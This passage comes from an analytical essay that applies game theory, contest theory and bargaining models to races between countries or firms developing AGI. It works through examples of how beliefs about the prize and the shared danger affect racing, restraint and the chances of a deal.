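Returns earned during the race can also make restraint unstable. With a shared danger of 25, restraint was stable in the one-shot game by a margin of 9. In a game lasting three rounds on average, a country would abandon restraint if accelerating alone earned it over 3 more per round. If the game lasted nine rounds on average, an extra 1 per round would be enough.

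Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. By their own condition, this is true only if countries do better under restraint than by hurrying in the rounds before AGI arrives. If they do better by hurrying, a longer wait makes cooperation harder. The model also assumes that the countries' pace doesn't change the chance of AGI arriving, so acceleration affects which country gets AGI first but not when it arrives.

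Countries that can react to each other have another way to sustain restraint. Under a strategy called a *grim trigger*, each restrains until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently. In the earlier case with a shared danger of 10 and an average of three rounds, suppose each country gets 5 per round if both restrain and 3 if both accelerate, while a country accelerating alone gets 7. Permanent acceleration against a rival that never reacts brings an extra 12 in all. If the rival responds after one round, the first country to accelerate ends up 9 worse off than if both had kept restraining. The threat works only if each country can tell what the other is doing.

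### Racing and pacing without an agreement

The race in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no finish line. Two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 to 1. Each earns a diffuse profit, which here grows at rate *a* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *b* with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

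The firms can either race at full speed or *pace*, meaning keep level with safety. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant, *h*, whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. The results then fall into three regions.

| Risk of disaster, *h* | Racing | Lasting pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Between the two limits | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
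| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower limit is the extra growth in profit that both firms get if they race together instead of pacing together. If the risk is smaller than that, neither firm has reason to hold back. The upper limit is the growth that one firm gives up if it slows down alone. If the risk is above that limit, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because the leader's capability determines the danger. If *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

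In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. If one firm is ahead, its rival races to catch up, and the leader has to wait until it does before they can pace together. The leader may accept this in return for lasting safety, but if safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing.

The formulas also imply, though the paper does not discuss it, that stronger rivalry can make pacing easier to sustain. If *b* rises from 1 to 1.8 in the example, the lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the upper limit stays at 1. Each firm's progress then harms the other so much that both gain little when they both race. In the single-prize models, by contrast, a larger gap between winning and losing always favours racing.

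Faster safety research also helps, because it lets the firms grow more without danger, so they sacrifice less by pacing. Patience can help too, because firms that care more about the future give more weight to the greater risks they will face later in a race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In an extension, a firm's rival sees a new model only when it is deployed, after a fixed delay. During the delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can never remove. With *h* at 0.75 in the example and the discount rate of 3 that the paper uses in its charts, pacing survives only if the delay is shorter than about 0.27 units of time. One unit is long enough for a firm racing alone to multiply its profit by about seven. In the region above the upper limit, pacing survives any delay.

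### How far a race goes

The other 2026 model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, is about how far two firms advance a technology before they stop. They advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Advancing is dangerous but using what already exists is not, so if both stop, the danger ends and they keep earning profit.

When each firm immediately sees the other stop, the more advanced technology always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced from the starting point. The upper limit is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had the same technology and it assumed the rival would advance no further. Neither firm goes beyond the upper limit, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too.

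One of the paper's examples shows how the form of the prize matters. Each firm's potential profit grows with its own technology, and the firm keeps a share of that profit that depends on its lead. The table uses the paper's illustrative numbers, in which the danger rises as the technology advances. The chances of disaster follow from the paper's formulas, but the paper does not report them.

| Share of a firm that is one unit ahead | Lower and upper limits | Chance of disaster by then |
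|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both 1.0 | 22% |
| 73% | 1.9 and 3.5 | 44% and 78% |
| 88% | 1.6 and 4.7 | 36% and 94% |

In the first row, a lead brings no extra share, and the firms stop early. As the share depends more on being ahead, the upper limit rises steeply, and so does the danger the firms may accept. The lower limit rises at first, then falls because a firm whose rival has never started soon holds nearly the whole share and has less to gain by continuing.

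If news of a stop arrives slowly, a firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In one of the paper's examples, this requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time, even though disaster arrives after an average of one unit while either firm is racing. Rivals who fully trust each other can therefore tolerate very long delays in the news.

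Mistrust does far more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be of a type that never stops, whatever the consequences. They find three levels of trust. In the same example, if news takes two units of time on average, the levels work out as follows:

- If each firm gives its rival less than about a 9 per cent chance of being rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never do.
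- Above about 17 per cent, stopping at once remains an equilibrium, and endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely. At 50 per cent, its probability is at most about 4 per cent.

The required trust is so low because in this example racing is almost suicidal and stopping is very valuable. If the danger were milder, stopping would require more trust.

When trust is low, faster news of whether a rival has stopped does not always help. It gives a firm a stronger reason to stop first, since a rational rival will soon respond. But the firm also loses less by racing until the rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. When the chance that the rival is rational is about 8 per cent, moderately faster news eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Only a much larger improvement makes it worthwhile to stop first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found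 that information about capability can help or harm, and the same is true of information about restraint.

The results also depend on danger ending when development ends. If existing systems stay dangerous, a firm that stops developing remains exposed. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case the danger restrains the race only if it is growing, however high its level. A uniformly higher level even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect disaster have less future profit to protect. As in the suicide region, a party has no reason to hold back for fear of a danger that its restraint would not reduce.

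### People in a laboratory race

The parties in the models calculate their moves, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and also paid more in that round. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after every further round.

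Unsafe choices raised a participant's own risk of a setback, which applied only if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum was higher, but they found no difference in safety between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

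The opponent's behaviour predicted participants' choices better. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one, other things being equal. When both had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds by about a quarter. This second result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out participants' first-round choices. They had planned neither analysis in advance.

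The response to unsafe opponents fits the models in which one side speeds up when the other does. But the experiment is a weak test of shared danger, because a setback harmed only the person who had taken the risk. It also kept the competition the same, so it cannot show whether a less concentrated payoff would have made the race less intense.

Timothy Cason, William Masters and Roman Sheremeta compared types of prize, though in contests without any danger. Standard theory predicts a large difference in effort. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. If the higher effort wins everything, the players randomize their effort and spend 50 each on average. If they split the prize in proportion to effort, each spends 25, because beyond that point another unit of effort costs more than the extra share is worth.

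*Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (2020) found that effort was indeed highest when the best performer took everything. The experiment also included a lottery in which effort raised the chance of winning the whole prize. People put in more effort in the lottery than under a proportional split, although theory predicts the same effort in both, and their payoffs were lower and more unequal. The paper attributes part of such departures from theory to the enjoyment of winning, which could make a race for a threshold more intense than the payoffs alone would justify.

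Their earlier experiment, *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (2010), let people decide whether to compete. Proportional prizes attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than a winner-take-all prize. Weaker contestants had little reason to enter a contest that the strongest would probably win, but a proportional prize offered them something for their effort. The stronger contestants performed equally well under both kinds of prize.

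### Replacing a threshold with diffuse gains

The RAND game shows the simplest effect of making a prize less decisive. If the total of *A* and *B* stays at 120, *x* at 0.3 and the shared danger at 10, but the payoffs change from 100 and 20 to 70 and 50, the prize gap falls from 80 to 20 and the gain from speed falls from 16 to 4. A country that accelerates alone now gets 54, less than the 60 it would get if both restrained, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Each country should restrain if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same.

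Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, though. As long as coming first is worth anything, a country in this game does best to accelerate if it is sure its rival will. Two sceptics who mistrust each other can therefore end up racing even though both think winning is worth little. In Roussel and colleagues' model, where a careful state may still win and prevent a catastrophe, a small enough winner's advantage removes this equilibrium as well.

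Diffuse gains also arrive gradually, so a party that cheats gets only a little more each year, and its rival has many years to retaliate. A threshold payoff comes all at once, and a party that cheats successfully just before the end leaves its rival no time to respond. The threat of retaliation is therefore a stronger deterrent when gains are diffuse, provided that each party can see what the other is doing.

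But a steady flow of benefits can also be a reason to hurry. Suppose coming first brings no advantage (*G* is zero) and the shared danger is still 10. Under RAND's condition for countries that keep to a fixed plan, mutual restraint then lasts only if *N*(*f* − *m*) is less than 10. If AGI is an average of three rounds away, restraint breaks down once accelerating alone gains a country about 3.3 more per round. If it is an average of nine rounds away, the limit is about 1.1. A sceptic who expects every improvement to bring some benefit and thinks AGI is a long way off may therefore accelerate without believing in a decisive threshold.

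## How differing beliefs about the prize change the incentive to race

A party that believes the technology is decisive can pull a sceptic into a race over a prize that the sceptic thinks is small. Whether this happens depends largely on how much a party gives up by accelerating, which the simple RAND game leaves out.

### The RAND game with separate beliefs

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same prize gap. The derivation below drops this assumption and gives each party its own *G*. A party that accelerates also pays a private cost, *k*, for the extra chips, staff and electricity. Let *h* = 0.5 − *x*, the amount by which accelerating raises a party's chance of coming first.

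Against a rival that restrains, accelerating is worth *hG* and costs *c* + *k*, because it creates the shared danger. Against a rival that accelerates, the danger already exists, so the cost is only *k*. There are then three kinds of party:

- If *hG* is below *k*, the party restrains whatever its rival does.
- If *hG* is between *k* and *c* + *k*, the party does whatever it is sure its rival will do.
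- If *hG* is above *c* + *k*, the party accelerates whatever its rival does.

Suppose *h* is 0.2 and *c* is 10. In the table, the believer expects 100 for coming first and 0 for coming second, a prize gap of 100. The sceptic expects 55 and 45, a gap of 10. The gain from speed is *h* times the gap, which is 20 for the believer and 2 for the sceptic.

| Own choice, rival's choice | Believer, *k* = 3 | Sceptic, *k* = 3 | Believer, *k* = 1 | Sceptic, *k* = 1 |
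|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain, restrain | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Accelerate, restrain | 57 | 39 | 59 | 41 |
| Restrain, accelerate | 20 | 38 | 20 | 38 |
| Accelerate, accelerate | 37 | 37 | 39 | 39 |

When *k* is 3, the believer accelerates and the sceptic restrains, whatever the other does. When *k* is 1, the sceptic would still prefer that both restrain, but if the believer accelerates, the sceptic now gets 39 by accelerating too and 38 by restraining. The believer accelerates regardless, so both race.

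The believer gets 57 when it races alone but 39 when the sceptic follows, which the sceptic will do if acceleration is cheap enough. The believer therefore has a motive to keep acceleration expensive for the sceptic. Export controls on chips could do this if they raise the sceptic's private cost from 1 to 3.

As in the original game, the shared danger does not affect how a party responds when its rival accelerates, so only the private cost of accelerating can stop the sceptic from following.

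In Roussel and colleagues' model, danger can keep the sceptic from racing, because a careful state might win and prevent a catastrophe. The model gives both states the same winner's advantage, *W*, but each state's best choice depends only on its own *W*, so the formulas also work when the two disagree about it. If two equally capable states at the lower uncertainty level both think losing control would be 1.2 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, a believer with a *W* of 1 races and a sceptic with a *W* of 0.2 pauses, whatever the other does. If both think it would be 3 times as bad, the sceptic still pauses, and the believer does best to pause too.

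### Believers who also fear the danger

In the RAND game with *k* at 3, the believer stops racing unconditionally once it estimates the shared danger at more than 17. Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that this would help. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that governments convinced enough about AGI to take its dangers seriously would also see that lasting economic and military dominance was at stake.

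The post answers him with a simple model. If neither state builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one state builds it alone, that state wins unless it loses control of the superintelligence, which would be a disaster for everyone. Mutual restraint is stable when the chance of losing control is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is now the value of winning and *D* the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable when that chance is above 10 per cent. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a state can't lose while its rival is holding back.

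The two states in the post value winning equally, but the formula applies to each separately. Suppose both put the harm from disaster at 900, while the believer values winning at 100 and the sceptic at 10. The believer prefers mutual restraint to racing alone only if the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent, while the sceptic's threshold is 1.1 per cent. If they agree that the chance is 5 per cent, the believer would still rather race alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the sceptic would prefer mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt.

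Aschenbrenner is probably right that people who come to believe in the prize often come to believe in the danger too, but that doesn't determine whether they will race. For example, a government that raises its estimate of the prize tenfold and its estimate of the danger a hundredfold has less reason to race than before.

### Contests in which the parties choose how much to spend

So far each party has had only two choices, but governments can also decide how hard to race. Economists model this decision as a contest. A *Tullock contest* works like the proportional split described earlier, except that a party's share of the total effort is its chance of winning the whole prize. A party's *valuation* is how much more winning is worth to it than losing, so it corresponds to the prize gap.

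Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a general formula for contests between unequal parties. If there are two parties who know each other's valuations and have the same cost of effort, a party that values the prize at *v* spends *v*²*w*/(*v* + *w*)², where *w* is its rival's valuation.

In an *all-pay auction*, also described earlier, the party that exerts more effort wins everything, and both parties randomize their effort. The average effort of the party with the higher valuation is half its rival's valuation. For the party with the lower valuation, it is *v*²/(2*w*), where *v* is its own valuation and *w* is its rival's. The table compares the two contests.

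| Valuations | Spending in a Tullock contest | Average spending in an all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 | 50 and 50 |
| 100 and 10 | 8.3 and 0.8 | 5 and 0.5 |
| 10 and 10 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 and 5 |

When a believer that values the prize at 100 faces a known sceptic that values it at 10, it spends less than it would against another believer: a third as much in the Tullock contest and a tenth as much in the all-pay auction. In the auction, the sceptic will never spend more than 10, so the believer never needs to either. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, set out this equilibrium, which is the only one when two parties have different valuations. The sceptic spends nothing 90 per cent of the time, and the believer's expected net gain is 90.

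The result goes back to Hillman and Riley's study of lobbying, *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (1989). They used it to explain why so few groups compete for political favours and why those groups spend so little compared with what the favours are worth.

In the Tullock contest, the believer reduces its effort because extra effort soon adds very little to its chance of winning. Spending 8.3 against the sceptic's 0.8 gives it a 91 per cent chance. Spending 25 would raise that to 97 per cent, but the increase is worth only about 6 to the believer and would require nearly 17 in extra spending.

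In the RAND game, the believer can't ease off like this, because it can only accelerate or restrain. It also gains 20 from speed whether or not the rival accelerates, so when the rival restrains, the believer's only reason to slow down is the shared danger, and a danger of 10 isn't enough. Deciding whether to launch a crash programme resembles this game, while setting next year's research budget is more like a contest.

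Lower spending doesn't necessarily make the race safer. The contest models don't include a shared danger, and in the RAND game a single hurried project is enough to create the full danger.

A believer may prefer such a contest to a fair lottery. Corchón calculates that a party that values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival does can expect more from the contest than from an even chance of getting the prize without competing. If the believer values the prize at 100 and the rival values it at 10, the believer can expect 83 from the contest and 50 from the lottery.

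Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that when two parties value a prize differently, raising the lower valuation makes both spend more, while raising the higher one makes the party that holds it spend more and the other spend less. Suppose a believer in the technology values the prize at 100 and a sceptic values it at 10, so that they spend 8.3 and 0.8. If the sceptic's valuation rises to 20, they spend 13.9 and 2.8. If the believer's rises to 200 instead, they spend 9.1 and 0.5. Persuading a sceptic that the technology might be decisive can therefore intensify the race much more than strengthening a believer's conviction.

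### When valuations are private

All these figures assume that each party knows how much the other values the prize. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, studied an all-pay auction in which each party knows only that its rival's valuation lies between zero and a certain maximum. If the two maximums start equal and one rises slightly, both parties spend more, however little uncertainty there is, whereas neither spends more after a slight rise in one party's valuation if both valuations are known.

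Suppose every valuation up to a maximum is equally likely. By Kirkegaard's formulas, two parties whose maximum is 10 spend 1.67 each on average. If one party's maximum rises to 12, its average spending rises to 1.93 and its rival's rises to 1.70. If the valuations are known and one rises from 10 to 12, the stronger party still spends 5, but the weaker one cuts its spending from 5 to 4.2. A slightly weaker party has less reason to give up when it might value the prize more than its rival does.

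Strong scepticism on one side still reduces spending by both. When each party's maximum valuation of the prize is 100, each spends 16.7. If one party's maximum falls to 10, the believer spends 4.3 and the sceptic 0.8. *Rent Seeking with Private Values* reports a similar pattern in another contest with private valuations, where both parties compete less aggressively if their valuations are more likely to be lopsided. For the believer to spend less, it must know that its rival is a sceptic, though not exactly what the prize is worth to that rival.

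### Misjudging what the rival believes

A *second-order belief* is a belief about what someone else believes. It doesn't affect the choice of a party that would do the same thing whatever its rival did, such as the believer in the first table, but it matters a great deal in a Tullock contest.

Suppose the believer mistakes the sceptic for another believer. It spends 25 and expects its rival to do the same. If a party values the prize at *v* and its rival spends *e*, its best reply is to spend √(*ve*) − *e*. This amount rises with *e* until *e* is a quarter of *v*, then falls to zero when *e* equals *v*. The sceptic values the prize at 10, so if it knows the believer will spend 25, its best reply is to spend nothing. The believer wins, but it spends three times what it would have spent if it had known its rival was a sceptic.

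The sceptic can make the same kind of mistake. Each party may assume that the other values the prize as it does, like the Americans who could not believe that China wasn't focused on AGI. The believer then spends 25 and the sceptic spends 2.5, which would be the right amount against another sceptic.

| Beliefs about the rival | Believer spends | Sceptic spends | Believer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
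| Both are right | 8.3 | 0.8 | 91% |
| Each thinks the other shares its valuation | 25 | 2.5 | 91% |
| Believer is wrong and the sceptic knows it | 25 | 0 | 100% |

When both are wrong, each spends three times as much as it would if both were right, but their chances of winning don't change, so the extra spending is wasted. By its own valuation, the sceptic now loses 1.6 on average by competing.

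In the two-choice game, second-order beliefs matter most to a believer that also fears the danger. If *c* is 25 and *k* is 3, the believer should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 68 per cent likely to do so. If it knows that its rival is a sceptic, it can count on restraint, because this sceptic holds back whatever the believer does. If it thinks its rival is another frightened believer, it can't be sure. If it then puts the chance of restraint at 50 per cent, it will race, even if the rival is actually a sceptic that would have held back and the believer would have preferred mutual restraint.

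With a private cost of 1, the mistake is hard to detect because the believer accelerates, the sceptic accelerates in reply, and the believer sees the behaviour it feared. *Against racing to AGI* makes the related point that a state's own actions affect how likely its adversary is to race. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race also tended to answer unsafe choices with unsafe choices. Someone who saw only the reply could easily mistake it for evidence of what that player had wanted from the start.

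### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is a classic account of this kind of problem. As Abraham and colleagues summarize it, states that try to make themselves more secure often threaten others unintentionally, especially when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Each state then feels it has to escalate in case the other takes advantage of it.

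AI makes those judgements difficult. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't easily be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that assessments of what it can do are often far off. They expect parties to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. It is also unclear whether military AI favours attack or defence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that drones and constant surveillance in Ukraine have made massed armoured assaults ruinous, which arguably favours the defender and would tend to stabilize a rivalry.

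Disagreement about the prize makes the dilemma worse. The sceptic sees the believer spending far more than the sceptic thinks the technology could ever be worth, and may decide that the believer has fallen for a fad or wants to dominate others. The believer may see its spending as self-defence, but it will have trouble explaining this. It would have to say that it fears what the sceptic could do with a decisive technology, and the sceptic doesn't think the technology is decisive.

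The believer may also fear the sceptic's ordinary military projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* that the mere impression that a state can find its adversary's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. A state that thinks its weapons are vulnerable may move closer to hair-trigger alert. The sceptic could thus provoke a dangerous reaction with a surveillance system that it considers useful but limited.

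### Why a sceptic can look like a believer

Suppose the believer thinks its rival is equally likely to be a believer or a sceptic, and then sees the rival accelerate. If believers always accelerate and sceptics do so 10 per cent of the time, the chance that the rival is a believer rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If sceptics accelerate 60 per cent of the time, it rises only to 63 per cent. Acceleration is therefore good evidence that a rival believes in a threshold only if sceptics seldom accelerate for other reasons.

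Sceptics may often accelerate too, because of what they can earn before AGI arrives. The sceptic in the first table, with a private cost of 3, loses 11 by accelerating alone, so an extra gain of 1 per round over an expected twelve rounds would be enough to make it accelerate. It wants better products and more productive factories this year and next, but to an outside observer it looks like a state racing to the AGI threshold.

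A state may also care about its position relative to its rival without expecting any decisive threshold, and two such states can still race at full speed. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and both cut safety work to the minimum because it slows them down. However, nothing in the payoff rewards safety, so a country would cut it even if it didn't care about its rival.

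A party's effort also depends on its costs. Baye and colleagues note that a higher valuation in their model can also represent greater ability, because a party's behaviour depends on the ratio of its valuation to its cost of effort. In a Tullock contest against a believer, a sceptic that values the prize at 10 but can develop the technology at a tenth of the usual cost makes exactly as much effort as a second believer would. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, call ability "strength" and valuation "motivation", and report earlier work in which more of one can compensate for less of the other. A country's rapid progress may therefore come from cheap electricity and plentiful engineers, and be weak evidence of what its leaders expect to win.

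Visible restraint can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose that 90 per cent of sceptics would show little sign of hurrying, but so would 80 per cent of believers, because they would hide their programmes. A believer that initially thought its rival was equally likely to be a sceptic or a believer, and then saw little sign of hurrying, would still put the chance that the rival was a believer at 47 per cent.

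What a state spends its money on may be better evidence of its beliefs about AGI than how much it spends. Abraham and colleagues combine the gains from developing AGI and from adopting it in a single payoff, but they suggest that states might pursue the two separately. They cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China on widespread use. A state that believes AGI will be decisive should put most of its effort into reaching the frontier first and keeping its methods secret. A sceptical state has more reason to help hospitals, factories and government offices use existing AI. However, a large data centre can serve either purpose, and outsiders cannot tell which one its owner intends.

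## When a deal acceptable to both sides exists

A believer and a sceptic could understand each other's views perfectly and still find no agreement that both would sign. The same thing happens in lawsuits, and economists have a simple formula for when a settlement is impossible. The formula also works for a technology race, with some changes, if each party knows what the other believes and neither changes its mind during the talks.

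### Optimists in a lawsuit

Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, sets out the standard model, which puts the earlier lawsuit into general terms. Let *J* be the award if the plaintiff wins and *L* the two sides' combined legal fees. The plaintiff puts its own chance of winning at *p*₁, and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at *p*₂. No settlement satisfies both if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *L*/*J*.

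The left side measures the parties' optimism relative to each other, and the right side is the share of the stakes that a settlement would save, which was 20 per cent in the earlier example.

When the formula rules out a settlement, the parties know that a trial will waste money whichever way the judge decides. They could both save their fees if the defendant paid the full award now, in a case the plaintiff is going to win, or if the plaintiff dropped a case it is going to lose. But each expects the judge to take its side, so each believes it can do no better than go to court. A mediator can help only by changing their beliefs or the cost of a trial.

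In practice, the two sides' expectations can differ widely. Yildiz describes a study of Florida malpractice cases between 1985 and 1999, in which Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs at first put their chance of winning at 96 per cent on average and defendants put the plaintiffs' chance at 30 per cent, while the true figure was about 50 per cent. If those expectations never changed, the parties would settle only if legal fees were at least 66 per cent of the award.

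### All-or-nothing verdicts

Optimism does more damage when the winner takes everything. In *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement*, Andreoni and Madoff (2007) asked why courts had to resolve about 40 per cent of the will disputes in one American county's records, but fewer than 8 per cent of other civil cases. In many civil cases a judge can choose the size of the award, but in a dispute over a will or gift an American judge can only uphold the transfer or reject it.

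In one model of litigation, the court rates the strength of a claim from 0 to 1. A judge with discretion awards the claimant a share of the prize equal to that strength. Under a winner-take-all rule, the claimant gets everything if the strength is above one half and nothing otherwise. An optimistic claimant thinks the case is more likely to be strong than the defendant does. The difference between a weak case and a strong one is worth the whole prize under the winner-take-all rule, whereas it is worth only part of the prize under discretion. The same optimism therefore makes the two sides disagree less under discretion about how much the claimant would win at trial.

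Suppose the prize is 100. A neutral observer would think every strength of case equally likely, but each side thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of having the better case. Under the winner-take-all rule each side expects to get 60, so their expectations add up to 20 more than the prize. Under discretion each expects only 55, and the excess is 10. A settlement therefore requires combined legal fees of at least 20 under the winner-take-all rule, but only 10 under discretion.

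Andreoni and Madoff tested this with 80 students, who played a brother and sister disputing $400,000 of their mother's money. Each pair had 15 minutes to settle in an online chatroom. If they failed, they received what a real judge had decided, minus $10,000 each in legal fees, and the experimenters paid them a small fraction of the result in cash. Ten of the 20 pairs who faced a judge with discretion settled, compared with 5 of the 20 who faced an all-or-nothing verdict.

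The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The difference is significant at the 1 per cent level in one test, but the baseline regression estimates a drop of 25 percentage points with a standard error of 15, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level. The estimated drop grows to between 28 and 47 points, and is mostly significant, when the analysis accounts for how far each pair disagreed about the facts or about a fair split. Risk aversion cannot explain the result, because an all-or-nothing verdict should make risk-averse people more willing to settle.

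The students also settled more often than the formula predicts. When the judge had discretion, the brothers expected to be awarded $245,000 on average, while the sisters expected the brothers to get $104,000. That difference is 35 per cent of the stakes, and the combined fees were only 5 per cent, so a typical pair should have gone to court. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, found something similar when failure to agree led to a winner-take-all outcome. Most people spent too much on preparing for disagreement, but many compromised even when conflict would have paid them more.

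Optimism also seems to matter less when people have more to lose by failing to agree. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* reports an experiment in which participants took a quiz before negotiating. An easy quiz tends to make people overconfident, and 15 per cent of negotiations failed after one, compared with 4 per cent after a hard quiz. After the easy quiz, 28 per cent of negotiations over a small sum failed, but none over a large sum did.

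An all-or-nothing decision can encourage settlement. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal in full, yet parties settle more often than when the arbitrator can pick any figure. Andreoni and Madoff explain that each party writes its own proposal and has a reason to moderate it so that the arbitrator will choose it. Rivals in a race for a threshold payoff can't moderate the outcome this way, because the technology determines what the loser gets.

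### When only the believer would race

The conditions below follow from the RAND game with separate beliefs. As before, *G* is the prize gap, *c* is the shared danger, *k* is the private cost of accelerating, and *h* is how much accelerating raises a party's chance of coming first. The number 1 marks the believer's estimates, and 2 marks the sceptic's.

With *k* at 3, the believer in the earlier example races and the sceptic does not. By racing alone the believer expects to gain *hG*₁ − *c*₁ − *k*, so it needs a side payment of at least that much to hold back. The sceptic would pay up to *hG*₂ + *c*₂, because the believer's restraint would restore the sceptic's even chance of coming first and remove the danger. A deal exists if

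*h*(*G*₁ − *G*₂) ≤ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *k*.

The left side is the difference between what the two parties think a head start is worth. The right side is the total they expect to save if the believer holds back, with each party estimating its own savings from its own beliefs. If they agreed on what a head start is worth, the left side would be zero and a deal would always exist.

If *h* is 0.2, the prize gaps are 100 and 10, and both parties put the danger at 10, then the believer asks for at least 7 and the sceptic would pay up to 12. Any payment in between would satisfy both. With these dangers and costs, a deal exists as long as the two prize gaps differ by at most 115.

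If the sceptic also doubts the danger and puts it at 1, it will pay no more than 3. The believer still asks for 7, so no deal exists. As in the lawsuit, the parties can't agree because their beliefs differ. Two believers would both race, and each would gain 13 from mutual restraint, while two sceptics would not race at all.

Even when a deal exists, the sceptic may resent having to compensate its rival. In the sceptic's view, the rival is endangering everyone for a prize that hardly exists, and now wants something in return for stopping.

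### When both would race

If *k* falls to 1, the sceptic races too. Each party then has an even chance of coming first, and mutual restraint would leave that chance unchanged, so the prize cancels out when either party compares restraint with racing. Each gains *c* + *k* from restraint, or 11 in this example, although one thinks the prize gap is 100 and the other 10. Even a sceptic that puts the danger, *c*, at 1 gains 2.

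Both parties can therefore want to sign without a side payment, even if they disagree completely about the prize. But the deal may not hold, because the believer would gain 9 by breaking it while the sceptic complied.

Low acceleration costs thus make an agreement easier to reach, because the believer can no longer expect to race alone. Export controls can have the opposite effect. If they raise the sceptic's private cost to 3 and leave the believer's at 1, the believer can race alone and expect 59, so it will demand at least 9 to hold back. The sceptic would pay up to 12, so a deal still exists, but the sceptic must now pay for restraint it could have had for nothing without the controls. The controls also reduce the combined gain from an agreement, from 22 to 3.

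### Who gives up the lead

The prize matters again if an agreement would change who is likely to win. Suppose both parties would race without an agreement, the leader would win 70 per cent of the time, and an agreement would give each an even chance. By signing, the leader would lose 20 percentage points of its chance of winning, or a fifth of its prize gap, and the follower would gain a fifth of its own. Each would also save *c* + *k*, which is again 11. The table shows what each party would gain by signing, before any side payment.

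| Leader and follower | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer leads sceptic | −9 | 13 | 4 |
| Two believers | −9 | 31 | 22 |
| Two sceptics | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Sceptic leads believer | 9 | 31 | 40 |

When the believer leads, it gives up something it values far more than its rival does. The sceptic can barely offer enough to compensate it, and if the danger were 7 instead of 10, the believer would ask for 12 and the sceptic would offer only 10. When the sceptic leads, it gives up something it considers nearly worthless but the believer values highly, so the difference in their beliefs widens the contract zone.

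In general, if an agreement lowers the leader's chance of coming first by *d*, the parties' combined gain is

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + 2*k* − *d*(*G*ₗ − *G*ᶠ),

where *G*ₗ is the leader's prize gap and *G*ᶠ the follower's. Lawsuits differ in this respect, because the plaintiff and defendant in the standard model agree about the size of the award and disagree about who will win it. More optimism always narrows their contract zone. A disagreement about the size of the prize can narrow the zone or widen it, depending on who gives up the lead.

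The negotiators could also let the leader keep its lead. If the odds stay at 70 to 30, the prize cancels out again, and the leader and the follower each gain 11. The follower may find these terms humiliating, but in this game it still does better than in a race.

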